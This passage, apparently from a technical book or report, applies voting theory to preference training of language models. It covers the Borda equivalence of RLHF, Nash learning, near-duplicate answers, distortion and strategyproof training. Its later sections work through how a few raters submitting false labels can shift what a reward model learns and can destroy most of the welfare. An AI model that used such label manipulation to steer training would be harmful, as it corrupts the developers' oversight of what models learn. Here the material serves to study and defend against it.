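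A rule based on head-to-head votes would have resisted the four raters' false ballots. Even with those ballots, A beats B and ties with C, and A is the only answer that doesn't lose to another. But Ada, Ben and Cleo's circle shows that people can manipulate these rules in other elections.

### Drawing lots

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) examines whether a voting rule can do better by using lotteries. Some strategyproof rules of this kind have no dictator, but every one of them is equivalent to a lottery over simple rules under which either only one voter's ballot counts or only two fixed options can win. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extends the result beyond ranked ballots.

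The best-known example is random dictatorship, which draws one ballot at random and picks its first choice. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, so a voter does best by putting her real favourite first. With the ten raters, A wins 50% of the time, B 40%, and C 10%, even though C is nearly everyone's last choice.

Another rule draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. This gives A a two-thirds chance and B a one-third chance, and C never wins. But the rule can pick an option that everyone likes less than another. If all ten raters ranked the answers A > B > C, B would still win whenever the draw was between B and C. Gibbard proved that with three or more options, the only strategyproof rules that never do this are random dictatorships, in which some voters may be more likely than others to be drawn.

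Random dictatorship also misses compromises. Suppose Ada values A at 100, B at 90 and C at 0, while Cleo values C at 100, B at 90 and A at 0. If they draw lots, each gets 50 on average, although both would much rather have B for certain. A strategyproof rule that never misses such an improvement must be an ordinary dictatorship. Gibbard considered all these mixtures "grossly defective" as ways for a community to make decisions.

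Lotteries may work better for a chatbot than for a town electing a mayor, since a chatbot answers similar questions many times and already chooses its words partly at random. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that always giving the same answer to a controversial question could be unfair, because any one answer leaves out something that matters to one side. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves, in a simplified linear setting, that a single model can reproduce the expected impact of a random dictatorship. But a lottery would be a bad way to answer a question about the safe dose of a drug, because one rater's mistake would affect some of the patients.

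### Questions with a single dimension

Arrow's first condition requires a rule to handle every possible set of rankings, but designers sometimes know that only certain kinds will occur. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options lie along a line and each person has a favourite point, with options getting worse as they move away from it on either side. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority preferences then never form a cycle, provided the number of voters is odd. The winner is the median voter's favourite, which is the middle one when all the voters' favourites are placed in order along the line.

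The median is also strategyproof. The three hospitals that wanted caution levels of 6, 4 and 2 could pull an average towards the levels they wanted by exaggerating. With the median, the hospital that wants 6 can ask for 10 and the result is still 4. It could change the result only by asking for less than 4, which would move the result further from 6.

The ten raters' preferences also fit on a line, with B at one end, A in the middle and C at the other. Preferences over three options are single-peaked if nobody ranks the middle option last, and none of the ten honestly ranks A last. In order along the line, their favourites are B four times, A five times and C once, so the fifth and sixth are both A, and A is the median. The four raters who prefer B can't move the median closer to B, because they are already at that end of the line. No such line exists for Ada, Ben and Cleo, because each of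 the three answers is somebody's last choice.

If the number of people is even, the two middle votes may differ. The economist Hervé Moulin solved this by adding fixed "phantom" votes. If two hospitals want 6 and 2, a phantom vote at 5 makes the median 5. The rule is still strategyproof, but the designer decided the outcome by choosing where to place the phantom.

Choosing the median only works if the question has one dimension and each person's preferences have one peak. A patient may want a chatbot either to explain a treatment fully or to send her to a doctor, and like a vague half-answer least, which gives her preferences two peaks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence that discussion sometimes brings a group's preferences closer to being single-peaked. The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If a caution level of 4 did serious harm at the hospital that wanted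 2, while the others hardly cared, the result would still be 4.

### Choices between two options

With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, because a false vote can help only the option the voter likes less. It also works well when a developer has to rely on a sample. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) proves that, with enough data, majority votes on yes-or-no questions agree with the whole population's preferences nearly as often as any available set of answers could.

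But whoever picks the two options has a lot of power. Suppose a chair puts Ada, Ben and Cleo's three answers to a series of two-way votes. The chair can get any result without anyone lying, just by choosing which pair goes first. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, the final winner is A, and if C faces A first, it is B.

RLHF collects comparisons between two answers at a time, but the reward model has to score many answers, so the choice is still among more than two options. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove the difficulty. Qiu proves versions of Arrow's theorem for systems that see only a sample of people's preferences on questions with three or more possible outcomes.

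### Ratings instead of rankings

Ratings let voters show how strongly they feel. Suppose the ten raters score the answers from 0 to 10. The five who prefer A give it 8 and B 7. The four who prefer B give it 9 and A 3, and the last rater gives A 5 and B 4. B wins 75 to 57 because its supporters have stronger preferences. But the five can exaggerate by giving A 10 and B 0, and A then wins 67 to 40.

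Having people grade the options, with grades such as "good" and "poor", avoids Arrow's theorem. If an odd number of people grade, ranking the options by median grade meets all five conditions, restated for grades. Arrow accepted late in life that his framework had left this possibility out.

Grading the options works only if people mean roughly the same thing by each grade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if people may have very different standards for a "good", the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. Precise numbers have the same weakness. Amartya Sen showed that knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another isn't enough to avoid this problem unless those strengths can be compared between people.

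Gibbard's theorem about misreporting also applies to grades. The median is strategyproof when people are choosing a single number, but not when they are grading two options and the one with the higher median wins. Suppose two raters have given A grades of 4 and 9 and have both given B an 8. A third thinks A deserves 7 and B deserves 5. If she grades honestly, the medians are 7 for A and 8 for B, so B wins. If she gives A a 10 instead, A's median rises to 9 and A wins.

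### Rules that make a useful lie hard to find

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed computational difficulty as a defence against misreporting, since a voter can't use a profitable misreport if finding it takes too long. They identified a rule for which finding a profitable misreport is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of options grows. The rule ranks options by their head-to-head victories and breaks ties by the total victories of the options each one defeated. The Borda rule lacks this protection, because a voter who knows the other ballots can put her favourite first and then fill each remaining place with whichever option threatens it least.

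NP-hardness describes the worst cases, so a rule can be NP-hard to manipulate even if most elections are easy to manipulate. Later research, including work by Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm in 2006, found that simple methods of manipulation often succeed in the kinds of elections that researchers usually simulate. Computational hardness also protects against manipulation only when there are many options. Three answers can be ranked in six ways and eight in 40,320, few enough for a laptop to try every ranking.

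In practice, most voters don't vote strategically because they don't know how others will vote and don't want to do the calculations. Conitzer and colleagues warn that designers often can't guarantee that voters won't know how others will vote, just as they can't keep a computer secure by hiding how it works.

A capable AI assistant could weaken both of these obstacles. It could estimate the other ballots from polls and earlier votes, simulate the count, and test thousands of possible reports for its principal in a few seconds. If everyone had one, each group would also have reason to expect the others to exaggerate. In the example with ten raters, mutual exaggeration led to a win for the answer that nine of them liked least.

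### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen found another conflict in 1970, between unanimity and personal freedom. He proved that no rule can guarantee two things for every possible set of preferences: that at least two people each have the final say over some private matter, and that the group never chooses an option when everyone prefers the same alternative.

In Amartya Sen's example, which Stanford University retells, two people called Prude and Lewd are deciding who, if anyone, should read a scandalous book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it than have nobody read it.

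If Prude decides what Prude reads, "nobody reads it" beats "Prude reads it". If Lewd decides what Lewd reads, "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody reads it". But both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it". Each option loses to another, so any choice violates either one person's freedom or the preference they share.

The trouble comes from preferences about what happens to other people, which Stanford University calls nosy preferences. If Prude and Lewd each cared only about their own reading, Lewd would read the book, Prude wouldn't, and neither would object. But nosy preferences about AI are common and often reasonable. For example, most people don't want a chatbot to help *anyone* build a bomb.

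### Whether the theorems forbid a democratically aligned AI

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's and Sen's theorems to RLHF and concludes that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible. Mishra infers from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule would let raters train a model while treating them all equally, and from Sen's that a democratic method can protect the private ethical preferences of at most one rater. Mishra proposes that developers publish their voting rules and build models for particular groups of users.

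Arrow's theorem supports the claim that no voting rule is uniquely democratic, but a rule can be democratic without meeting all of Arrow's conditions. The Borda rule counts every ballot equally, always produces a ranking and respects unanimity. It violates only independence. If that made it undemocratic, ordinary elections with three or more candidates would be undemocratic too. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that Arrow's theorem makes the will of the people an incoherent idea, but someone who rejects that conclusion about elections can't use the theorem to rule out democratic AI.

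Mishra claims more than Sen's theorem proves. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible set of preferences, but many people's private choices can be respected at once when their preferences don't clash in the way Prude's and Lewd's do. Mishra's own example has no such clash, although Mishra finds a contradiction in it. Two raters consider three statements: that a political party is fascist, that it is not, and that it is too complicated to label. One rater prefers "complicated", then "fascist", then "not fascist". The other prefers "not fascist", then "complicated", then "fascist". The second rater's ranking satisfies both of the individual rights in the example and the raters' one shared preference, for "complicated" over "fascist".

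A better argument for Mishra's conclusion is that if a company trains one chatbot for everybody, users have no private sphere, and even the chatbot's sense of humour is a collective decision. Developers can fix much of this by letting each user choose their chatbot's tone. Choices that affect other people, such as whether the chatbot helps with weapons, would still need a common rule.

Conitzer and colleagues also consider building separate systems for groups that disagree, just as diners may split up when they can't agree on a restaurant. They add that this could divide people unnecessarily or create AI systems with conflicting goals, and that a national government may need one system for everyone.

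They disagree with Mishra mainly about what to do with the impossibility theorems, which they treat as a reason to compare rules and decide which properties matter for a particular job. Protection against people who vote under several names is essential online but pointless in a meeting where colleagues raise their hands. Democracies normally give every voter equal weight, but a developer might reasonably give more weight to experienced raters. And because a language model can produce many versions of nearly the same answer, a rule for chatbots shouldn't let near-copies help or hurt an answer's chances.

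*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a 2024 project in which researchers adapted a voting rule to guarantee properties that other training methods could violate.

Mishra's proposal that developers publish their voting rules fits this approach. The 23 ballots show that two companies could collect the same honest rankings from the same raters and still train their models towards different answers by using different voting rules. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the loss function, the formula that training minimises, a "hidden ballot box". Outsiders can't judge whether a developer made a sensible trade-off unless they know which rule it used.

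If raters have no stake in the result, a developer can choose a rule based on how well it handles honest disagreement. The three hospitals do have a reason to exaggerate, so for them the median is probably worth its drawbacks.

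## Identifying the voting rule built into preference training

Under ideal conditions, RLHF matches the Borda rule exactly, because the fitted reward model ranks answers in the order of their Borda scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. The central equation dates from 1929, when Ernst Zermelo published it in a paper on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

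### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda order

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Take one prompt and a fixed set of answers, and let P(y ≻ z) be the share of raters who prefer answer y to answer z. Write σ for the logistic curve, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). The fit picks the scores r that minimise the loss

L(r) = −Σ P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different answers. The loss is high when the scores give a low probability to choices that raters often make.

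At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. For answer y, this means that

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y ≻ z)

where both sums run over the other answers z. The right side adds up the shares of raters who prefer y to each rival, and the left side adds up the shares that the scores predict. The fit can get individual pairs wrong, but each answer's total has to come out right.

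We still need to show that a higher total means a higher score. If each answer also ties with itself, both sides gain ½, and the left side becomes f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z)) is the same function for every answer. Each term rises with t, so f does too, and one answer scores higher than another exactly when its total is higher. Ranking answers by their totals gives the Borda order, because the Borda rule gives an answer a point each time a voter ranks it above another.

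For example, if the ten raters who compared A, B and C report honestly, A beats B in 60% of comparisons, and A and B each beat C in 90%. The average win rates against the other two answers are 0.75 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.10 for C. Only the gaps between scores matter, so we can set C's score to 0. The best fit then gives A a score of 2.38 and B a score of 2.04.

These scores predict that A beats B 58.5% of the time, A beats C 91.5% and B beats C 88.5%. Each prediction is slightly wrong, but A's two predicted win rates add up to the correct total of 150%, and B's add up to the correct total of 130%. No set of scores could match all three pairs, because A and B do equally well against C, which would require equal scores, but A also beats B.

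The proof assumes that the developer knows the true share for every pair, that the fit can set each answer's score independently, and that both answers in a comparison are drawn independently from the same pool. An answer's Borda score is then its win rate against answers drawn from that pool. Stanford University warns that real pipelines may show raters too many long or controversial answers, and that different raters may label different pairs. The Borda rule therefore describes the method's aim well, but describes a deployed system's behavior less accurately. Stanford's chapter also links the Borda rule to direct preference optimization, which trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

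### What the Borda order rewards

The Borda rule favours answers that few people dislike. Suppose six raters honestly rank A > B > C and four rank B > C > A. A majority prefers A to B and to C, but four raters rank A last and none rank B last. A's average win rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.7, so the reward model puts B first.

Many people would call B a sensible compromise, but critics of the Borda rule say it can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. This effect may explain why a chatbot gives inoffensive answers to every contested question, although written guidelines for raters could produce the same behaviour.

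### How training turns a small gap into a large one

The gap between A and B in the ten-rater fit is only 0.34. How much that matters depends on β, the strength with which training pushes the model towards high scores. If the base model gives all three answers equally often, the trained model's probabilities are:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5% | 39.4% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 84.7% | 15.3% | under 0.1% |
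| 10 | 96.8% | 3.2% | under 0.1% |

Four of the ten raters think B is the best answer, but at β = 10 the model almost never gives it. A small error in the scores can therefore have a large effect on the model.

The most common answer also depends on the base model. If the base model gives B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, B remains the most common answer until β passes about 6. In this case the Borda order shows which answers training makes more common relative to the base model, but the most common answer can still differ from the Borda winner.

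### Majority labels and Nash learning

Developers sometimes collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority's labels as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that training on these majority labels changes the voting rule to the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win.

With the ten raters, the order is still A, B, C, but the gaps change size. The data now show A beating B every time, so moving their scores further apart would keep improving the fit, and developers have to add a penalty on large scores to stop this. With this penalty, the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C, although one majority was 60% and the other was 90%.

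*Nash learning from human feedback* drops the single score. The developer trains a preference model that takes two answers and predicts which one raters would prefer. Training works like a game between two policies, where the policy that produces the preferred answer wins. The aim is a policy that no other policy beats on average, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game. The developer approaches this equilibrium by having the policy compete against versions of itself, with a penalty for drifting from the base model.

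Without that penalty, and with a fixed set of answers, the result is a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*. The margin of y over z is the share of raters who prefer y minus the share who prefer z. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the answers so that an answer drawn from it has an average margin of at least zero over every answer. If one answer beats all the others, it gets a probability of 100%. If the majorities form a cycle, the lottery spreads the probability over several answers.

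The 23 voters from the earlier election had such a cycle. A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three and C beats A by seven. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with probability 7/11 and C with probability 1/11. Against an opponent who always plays A, it has a 7/11 chance of picking B and losing by one vote, and a 1/11 chance of picking C and winning by seven, so its average margin is zero.

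| Voters | Ordinary fit (Borda) | Majority labels (Copeland) | Nash learning (maximal lottery) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten raters | A | A | A 100% |
| Six A > B > C, four B > C > A | B | A | A 100% |
| 23 voters with a cycle | C | Three-way tie | B 64%, A 27%, C 9% |

In the last row, the ordinary fit ranks C first, while Nash learning gives C the lowest probability. So a developer who changes only the training method may change which group of raters' preferences the model follows.

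### Near-duplicate answers

Under the Borda rule, adding copies of an answer can change how it ranks against the others. With the same 23 voters, C has 25 Borda points and B has 24. If the developer adds an exact copy of B and voters split evenly between the two versions, C wins 10 of its 23 comparisons with the copy and rises to 35 points. B wins half of its comparisons with the copy, or 11.5, and moves into first place with 35.5 points, although no voter has changed their mind.

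Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard fit has this weakness with near-copies too. They tested it on the prompt "Describe Paris", using a small OpenAI model to write the answers and to simulate three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original answers, the reward model gave romance the highest average score. After they added near-copies, art scored highest.

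Their remedy weights each answer by how unusual it is. They represent every answer as a point in space, using a standard technique that places similar texts close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data, and the loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of its two answers. In one illustration, three answers sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The copy gets 0.395, and the third answer's own weight falls to 0.025. In the example with 23 voters, C comes first again if B and its copy share one answer's weight.

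In the Paris test, the weighted fit gave food, art and romance roughly the same scores with and without the copies. This is a single experiment with simulated raters, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how often duplicates cause trouble in practice. They also assume many comparisons for each pair, whereas real raters often see newly written answers that appear only once. The developer still has to decide what counts as similar. If the method places a polite refusal and a rude one close together, it will treat them as near-copies, even if raters care a lot about the difference.

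Maximal lotteries ignore exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still affect them, however small the difference.

### Rankings that contradict every rater

If all raters prefer one answer to another, a reward model should rank it higher. It does when every answer has its own score, because the preferred answer does at least as well as the other against every other answer and wins the direct comparison between the two. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses this to argue that, with unlimited data, a single reward model will rank safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour whenever all raters do.

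A real reward model has to score answers nobody has rated, so it calculates scores from features of the text instead of keeping a separate score for every possible answer. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest such model, a linear one, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. They proved that it can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the other.

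The two features in their counterexample could be length and warmth. With answer R as the zero point for both, answer P has a length of 2 and a warmth of 1, and answer Q has 1 of each. Sixty percent of raters like length and warmth equally and rank P > Q > R. The other 40% want short answers, don't care about warmth, and rank R > Q > P. The best fit gives P exactly twice Q's score. P is twice as long as Q but equally warm, so warmth must get zero weight, and the reward is about 0.27 times the length.

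Suppose each answer also has a near-copy. The copy of R is slightly shorter and warmer than R, with length −0.01 and warmth 0.02. The first group prefers the copy because the extra warmth outweighs the lost length, and the second group prefers it because it is shorter. But the near-copies hardly change the fit, because the large disagreements over P, Q and R dominate the loss. The fit still rewards length almost exclusively, so the copy scores below R even though both groups prefer it.

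*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* shows that more flexible reward models don't necessarily solve the problem. Training can still produce a reward model that disagrees with unanimous raters when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with bounded weights and one hidden layer of any fixed width above one. Real reward models usually have many layers, so the network result doesn't cover them directly. The proofs also don't show how often a commercial reward model would disagree with unanimous raters.

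Large groups of raters seldom all agree, but unanimity is more common when the voters are written principles, as they are in the same paper. When a developer judges answers by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one answer will often be better on all three, and a reward model that scores the other answer higher is clearly wrong.

Switching to majority labels doesn't help. Ge and colleagues proved that any linear rule based only on majority preferences must sometimes overrule a unanimous population. They propose a version of the Copeland rule instead, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out step by step. The rule fills the ranking from the top, each time picking the remaining answer with the most majority wins, provided that some linear reward fits the ranking so far. It never puts an answer above one that everyone prefers, and it reproduces the majority's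 ranking whenever majority preferences form a ranking that a linear reward can express.

The drawback is that the developer has to solve a series of optimisation problems, whose number grows with the square of the number of answers. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that works with incomplete comparisons and majority cycles. On synthetic and real data, it violated unanimity and majority preferences less often than the Bradley–Terry fit. How to run it efficiently on large sets of answers is still an open question.

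*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* keeps the ordinary loss and changes the data. In the example, the comparisons between P, Q and R involve large differences in features, while the unanimous comparison involves a tiny one. A linear reward always respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and all the differences have the same size. Even coverage is not enough if the sizes vary. A developer could rescale the differences, but real answers won't cover every direction evenly, so the guarantee is only a guide to collecting better data.

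### How much welfare the method can lose

Even a perfect Borda ranking can serve people badly, because a comparison shows which answer a rater prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Poorer students may be unable to afford college without the grant. If 80% of users lose 1 point of utility from the information and 20% gain 10, including it raises average utility by 1.2 points, but four in five comparisons favour leaving it out.

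In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how bad this can get. They assume that each rater values every answer between 0 and 1, and picks y over z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))), where u is that rater's utility. η measures how reliably raters choose the answer they value more. This is Halpern and colleagues' notation; Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it is unrelated to the β used in training. With η = 5, a rater picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99% of the time, but when two answers differ by only 0.2, the rater picks the better one 73% of the time.

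A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility any policy could reach divided by the average utility the method's policy reaches, in the population where this ratio is largest. A method with a distortion of 1 always reaches the highest possible average utility, while one with a distortion of 2 may give users only half of it.

No method can guarantee a distortion of 1 if each rater makes only one comparison. Suppose η = 5, and 4.8% of raters value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 95.2% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.02. The small group picks A almost every time and the large group leans only slightly against it, so A wins half of its comparisons, and the other answers also tie with each other. The data would look the same if another answer had A's role, yet A's average utility is 0.048 and that of each other answer is 0.019.

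Gölz and colleagues proved that when there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is about 2.5 for η = 5 and 5 for η = 10. Nash learning achieves exactly this. If RLHF is free to move as far from the base model as it likes, its distortion is at most D², or about 6.4 for η = 5. For large η it is at least about η, which is twice as high as for Nash learning.

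The difference grows when the model has to stay close to the base model, as it does in practice. RLHF's distortion can then rise exponentially with η. Suppose η = 5 again, and 97% of raters value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. The other 3% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. A beats B in 71% of direct comparisons, but both nearly always lose to C. B does slightly better against C, winning 3.6% of the time to A's 3.2%, because its few supporters choose it so reliably. If C appears 200 times as often as A or B in the comparisons, the fit depends mostly on comparisons with C, and B gets a higher score than A.

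This does no harm if the model can answer C. But if the base model rarely produces C, and training can't move the model far enough to change that, RLHF will favour B over A, even though B's average utility is 0.03 and A's is 0.19. Nash learning avoids the mistake because it compares A and B directly. Its distortion is at most D, measured against the best policy that is equally close to the base model.

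These are worst cases, and the last one depends on raters seeing answers very different from the base model's. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when raters compare the base model's own answers. Their results also apply to Arena's leaderboard, which uses the same Bradley–Terry fit. The top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than one below it. Arena also shows visitors new and highly ranked models more often, which could increase the error.

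Asking raters better questions may help more than adopting a better voting rule. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that, under certain assumptions, the mix of preferences in a population can be identified from two comparisons per rater, but not from one. A developer who records which labels came from the same rater may already have this information. The time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

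### Checks to run on a reward model

A developer can test how duplicates affect the reward model by picking some prompts, adding several paraphrases of one answer, collecting labels for them and fitting the model again. The scores and order of the other answers should hardly change. Another useful check is to add up the probabilities that the trained model gives to all versions of the same answer, because this total can grow even if no single version looks unusual.

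Testing for unanimity needs specially collected labels, because most pairs in ordinary data have only one rater. The developer could ask 20 people about each of several hundred pairs, keep the pairs on which all 20 agree, and count how many the reward model gets wrong. Even when all 20 agree, the share of the wider population that agrees could still be as low as 86%, so an occasional reversal isn't proof of a fault. The set should include pairs that differ in one small respect, since the counterexample depends on such a difference. A developer who uses written principles can run the same test on pairs where one answer is better by every principle.

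Reward models are usually measured by how often they agree with raters' choices, but this average can hide low agreement with some raters. In the ten-rater example, the model ranks A > B > C and agrees with 80% of the choices overall. It agrees with every choice of the five raters who prefer A, two-thirds of the choices of the four who prefer B, and only a third of the last rater's choices. Developers should therefore report agreement separately for each group of users they know about, such as speakers of different languages or people with different incomes.

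They should do the same for the trained model, at more than one value of β. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* measures each person's welfare as the utility they gain from the model's choices compared with random choices. In its linear setting, stronger training helps people whose preferences point the same way as the model's and hurts those whose preferences point the other way, so a group that does reasonably well at β = 1 may do badly at β = 10.

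Sometimes the developer doesn't know which groups disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one, and a wide range is a sign of hidden disagreement. They tried this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others had judged whether the model refused harmful requests. The method detected that the two goals conflicted, even though the reward models weren't given the task behind each label. A developer could use it to find the prompts where raters disagree most and ask more people about them.

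## Working out how far one rater can distort what a model learns

Four of the ten raters could make the Borda rule choose B by pretending that A was the worst answer. The standard reward fit follows the Borda order, so the same lie also changes what a model learns from their labels.

### Refitting the reward model to false labels

The four raters' true ranking is B > A > C, but they now label every pair as if they ranked B > C > A. This changes only the comparisons between A and C, where A's share of wins falls from 90% to 50%. A's average win rate drops from 0.75 to 0.55, C's rises from 0.10 to 0.30, and B's stays at 0.65. With C's score set to 0 again, the best fit gives B a score of 0.99 and A a score of 0.71.

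The labels comparing A with B haven't changed, and 60% of them still favour A, but the fit now predicts that A beats B only 43% of the time. The fit has to match each answer's total number of wins, so a lie about A and C also affects what the model learns about A and B.

Training then magnifies the change. If the base model gives all three answers equally often and β = 5, the results depend on how many of the four raters misreport:

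| Raters who misreport | Score of A | Score of B | Model gives A | Model gives B | Model gives C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.38 | 2.04 | 84.7% | 15.3% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.66 | 69.0% | 31.0% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 50.0% | 50.0% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 32.5% | 67.3% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 19.4% | 80.0% | 0.6% |

A policy responds to small changes in the scores, so a rater can gain from lying without changing which answer comes first, as one rater does here by doubling B's probability. In the election, one false ballot was useless because A still won.

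The lie is riskier when training is gentle. With β = 1, four false rankings raise B from 39% to 47%, but they also raise C, the raters' real last choice, from 5% to 17%. If the raters value B at 1 and C at 0, lying benefits them only if they value A below about 0.38. With β = 5, lying benefits them for almost any value of A.

### A model of strategic raters

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study the problem more generally. They describe each answer by a list φ of features such as length or warmth. Each rater i has a private list of weights, θ_i, and values an answer at θ_i · φ, the weighted sum of its features.

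The developer decides which pairs each rater sees. An honest rater's labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with her true weights, so she usually picks the answer she values more. A strategic rater's labels follow the same model, but with false weights that she chooses.

Let D_i be rater i's labels if she is honest, D_i′ her labels if she uses false weights, and D_−i everyone else's labels. Let J_i be the value she gets, by her true weights, from the policy π that training produces. The training method is strategyproof if

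E[J_i(π(D_i, D_−i))] ≥ E[J_i(π(D_i′, D_−i))]

for every rater, every set of false weights and every set of labels from the others. E means the average over the randomness in her own labels. Raters in this model care about how the finished model behaves, and the reward scores matter to them only as a means to that.

A rater can gain by misreporting her preferences. In a small example, one rater cares only about detail and another only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. A balanced answer has ½ of each feature, and a dry answer has ¾ detail and no warmth. The balanced answer is worth a total of 1 to the two raters and the dry one ¾, so a developer who maximises total value picks the balanced answer. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, the balanced answer appears to be worth nothing to her, and its total falls to ½, below the dry answer's ¾. The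 developer then picks the dry answer, and the first rater gets ¾ instead of ½.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use examples like this to show that raters can manipulate two methods from earlier research. One makes a separate, cautious estimate of each rater's reward and maximises the average. The other maximises the reward of the worst-off rater. Both differ from the ordinary method, which pools everyone's labels into a single fit.

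### Overstating a feature nobody cares about

One strategic rater can destroy nearly all the value that the averaging method produces. Suppose five raters judge answers that differ in accuracy, mentions of a certain football club, and semicolons. The method allows weights of up to 1. Four raters give accuracy a weight of 0.25 and care about nothing else. The fifth gives the football club a weight of 1, and nobody cares about semicolons.

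There are two possible answers. The first scores 0.9999 on accuracy and 0 on every other feature. The second scores 0.99995 on semicolons, 0.01 on football and 0 on accuracy. If everyone is honest, the first answer has a total value of 0.9999 and the second has 0.01.

The fifth rater now labels pairs as if she cared only about semicolons, with a weight of 1. The second answer's apparent total becomes 0.99995, just enough to win. She gains 0.01, and the total true value falls by 99%. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the loss can come arbitrarily close to 100%. More data would not help, because the developer has already learned her false weights perfectly.

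The lie works in this example because the other four raters care fairly little about accuracy. In a direct comparison, each would pick the accurate answer only 56% of the time, while the fifth rater picks the answer with semicolons 73% of the time. If the four had each given accuracy a weight of 1, its total weight would have been about 4 and the lie would have failed. With 1,000 raters, the same lie works only if the other 999 have weights of about 0.001 each.

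A developer could block this attack by rescaling all raters' weights to the same overall size. But the developer would then ignore that some people really do feel more strongly than others, such as the students who couldn't afford college without a Pell Grant.

### Why strategyproof training can lose most of the welfare

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that every strategyproof method for k raters will, under some preferences, achieve at most 1/k of the highest possible average welfare, even with unlimited data.

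The proof turns any election with k voters into a training problem with one prompt, a possible answer for each option, and a rater for each voter. Every answer has its own feature, so a rater's weights are the values she gives the answers. She values her first choice at 1, her second at slightly less than 1, and the rest at close to 0, in the order she ranked them.

The training method now works as a voting rule, because it turns the voters' preferences into an answer. If raters can't gain by misreporting their weights, voters can't gain by misreporting their rankings. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance must have either a dictator or at most two possible winners.

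Suppose there are five raters and the first is the dictator. She values answer A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other four value B at 1 and A at 0. The method must choose A, which has a total value of 1, although B's total is 4.99. As her value for B approaches 1, the ratio of A's total to B's approaches one-fifth. If only two answers can ever win, the result is even worse when all five raters consider those two nearly worthless and agree that two others are good.

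Trained models choose their answers at random, so the proof also has to cover policies that assign probabilities to several answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on Gibbard's theorem about lotteries, but they assume that any rule that depends on only one voter's ballot must pick her favourite, when it could also pick her first or second choice with equal probability.

A simpler argument avoids this gap. Suppose each of the five raters values only her own favourite answer, and all five favourites are different. The probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so the method must give at least one rater's favourite a probability of 20% or less. Now suppose her preference becomes a thousand times stronger than anyone else's, so that nearly all the welfare depends on that answer. A strategyproof method can't make her favourite more likely, because then she would have gained by exaggerating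 when her preference was ordinary. The method therefore achieves at most about a fifth of the best possible welfare.

A random dictatorship with equal chances does at least this well if no rater values any answer below 0. Each rater gets her favourite answer at least one time in five, and no policy could do better for her than giving her favourite every time. So 1/k is the best ratio a strategyproof method can guarantee.

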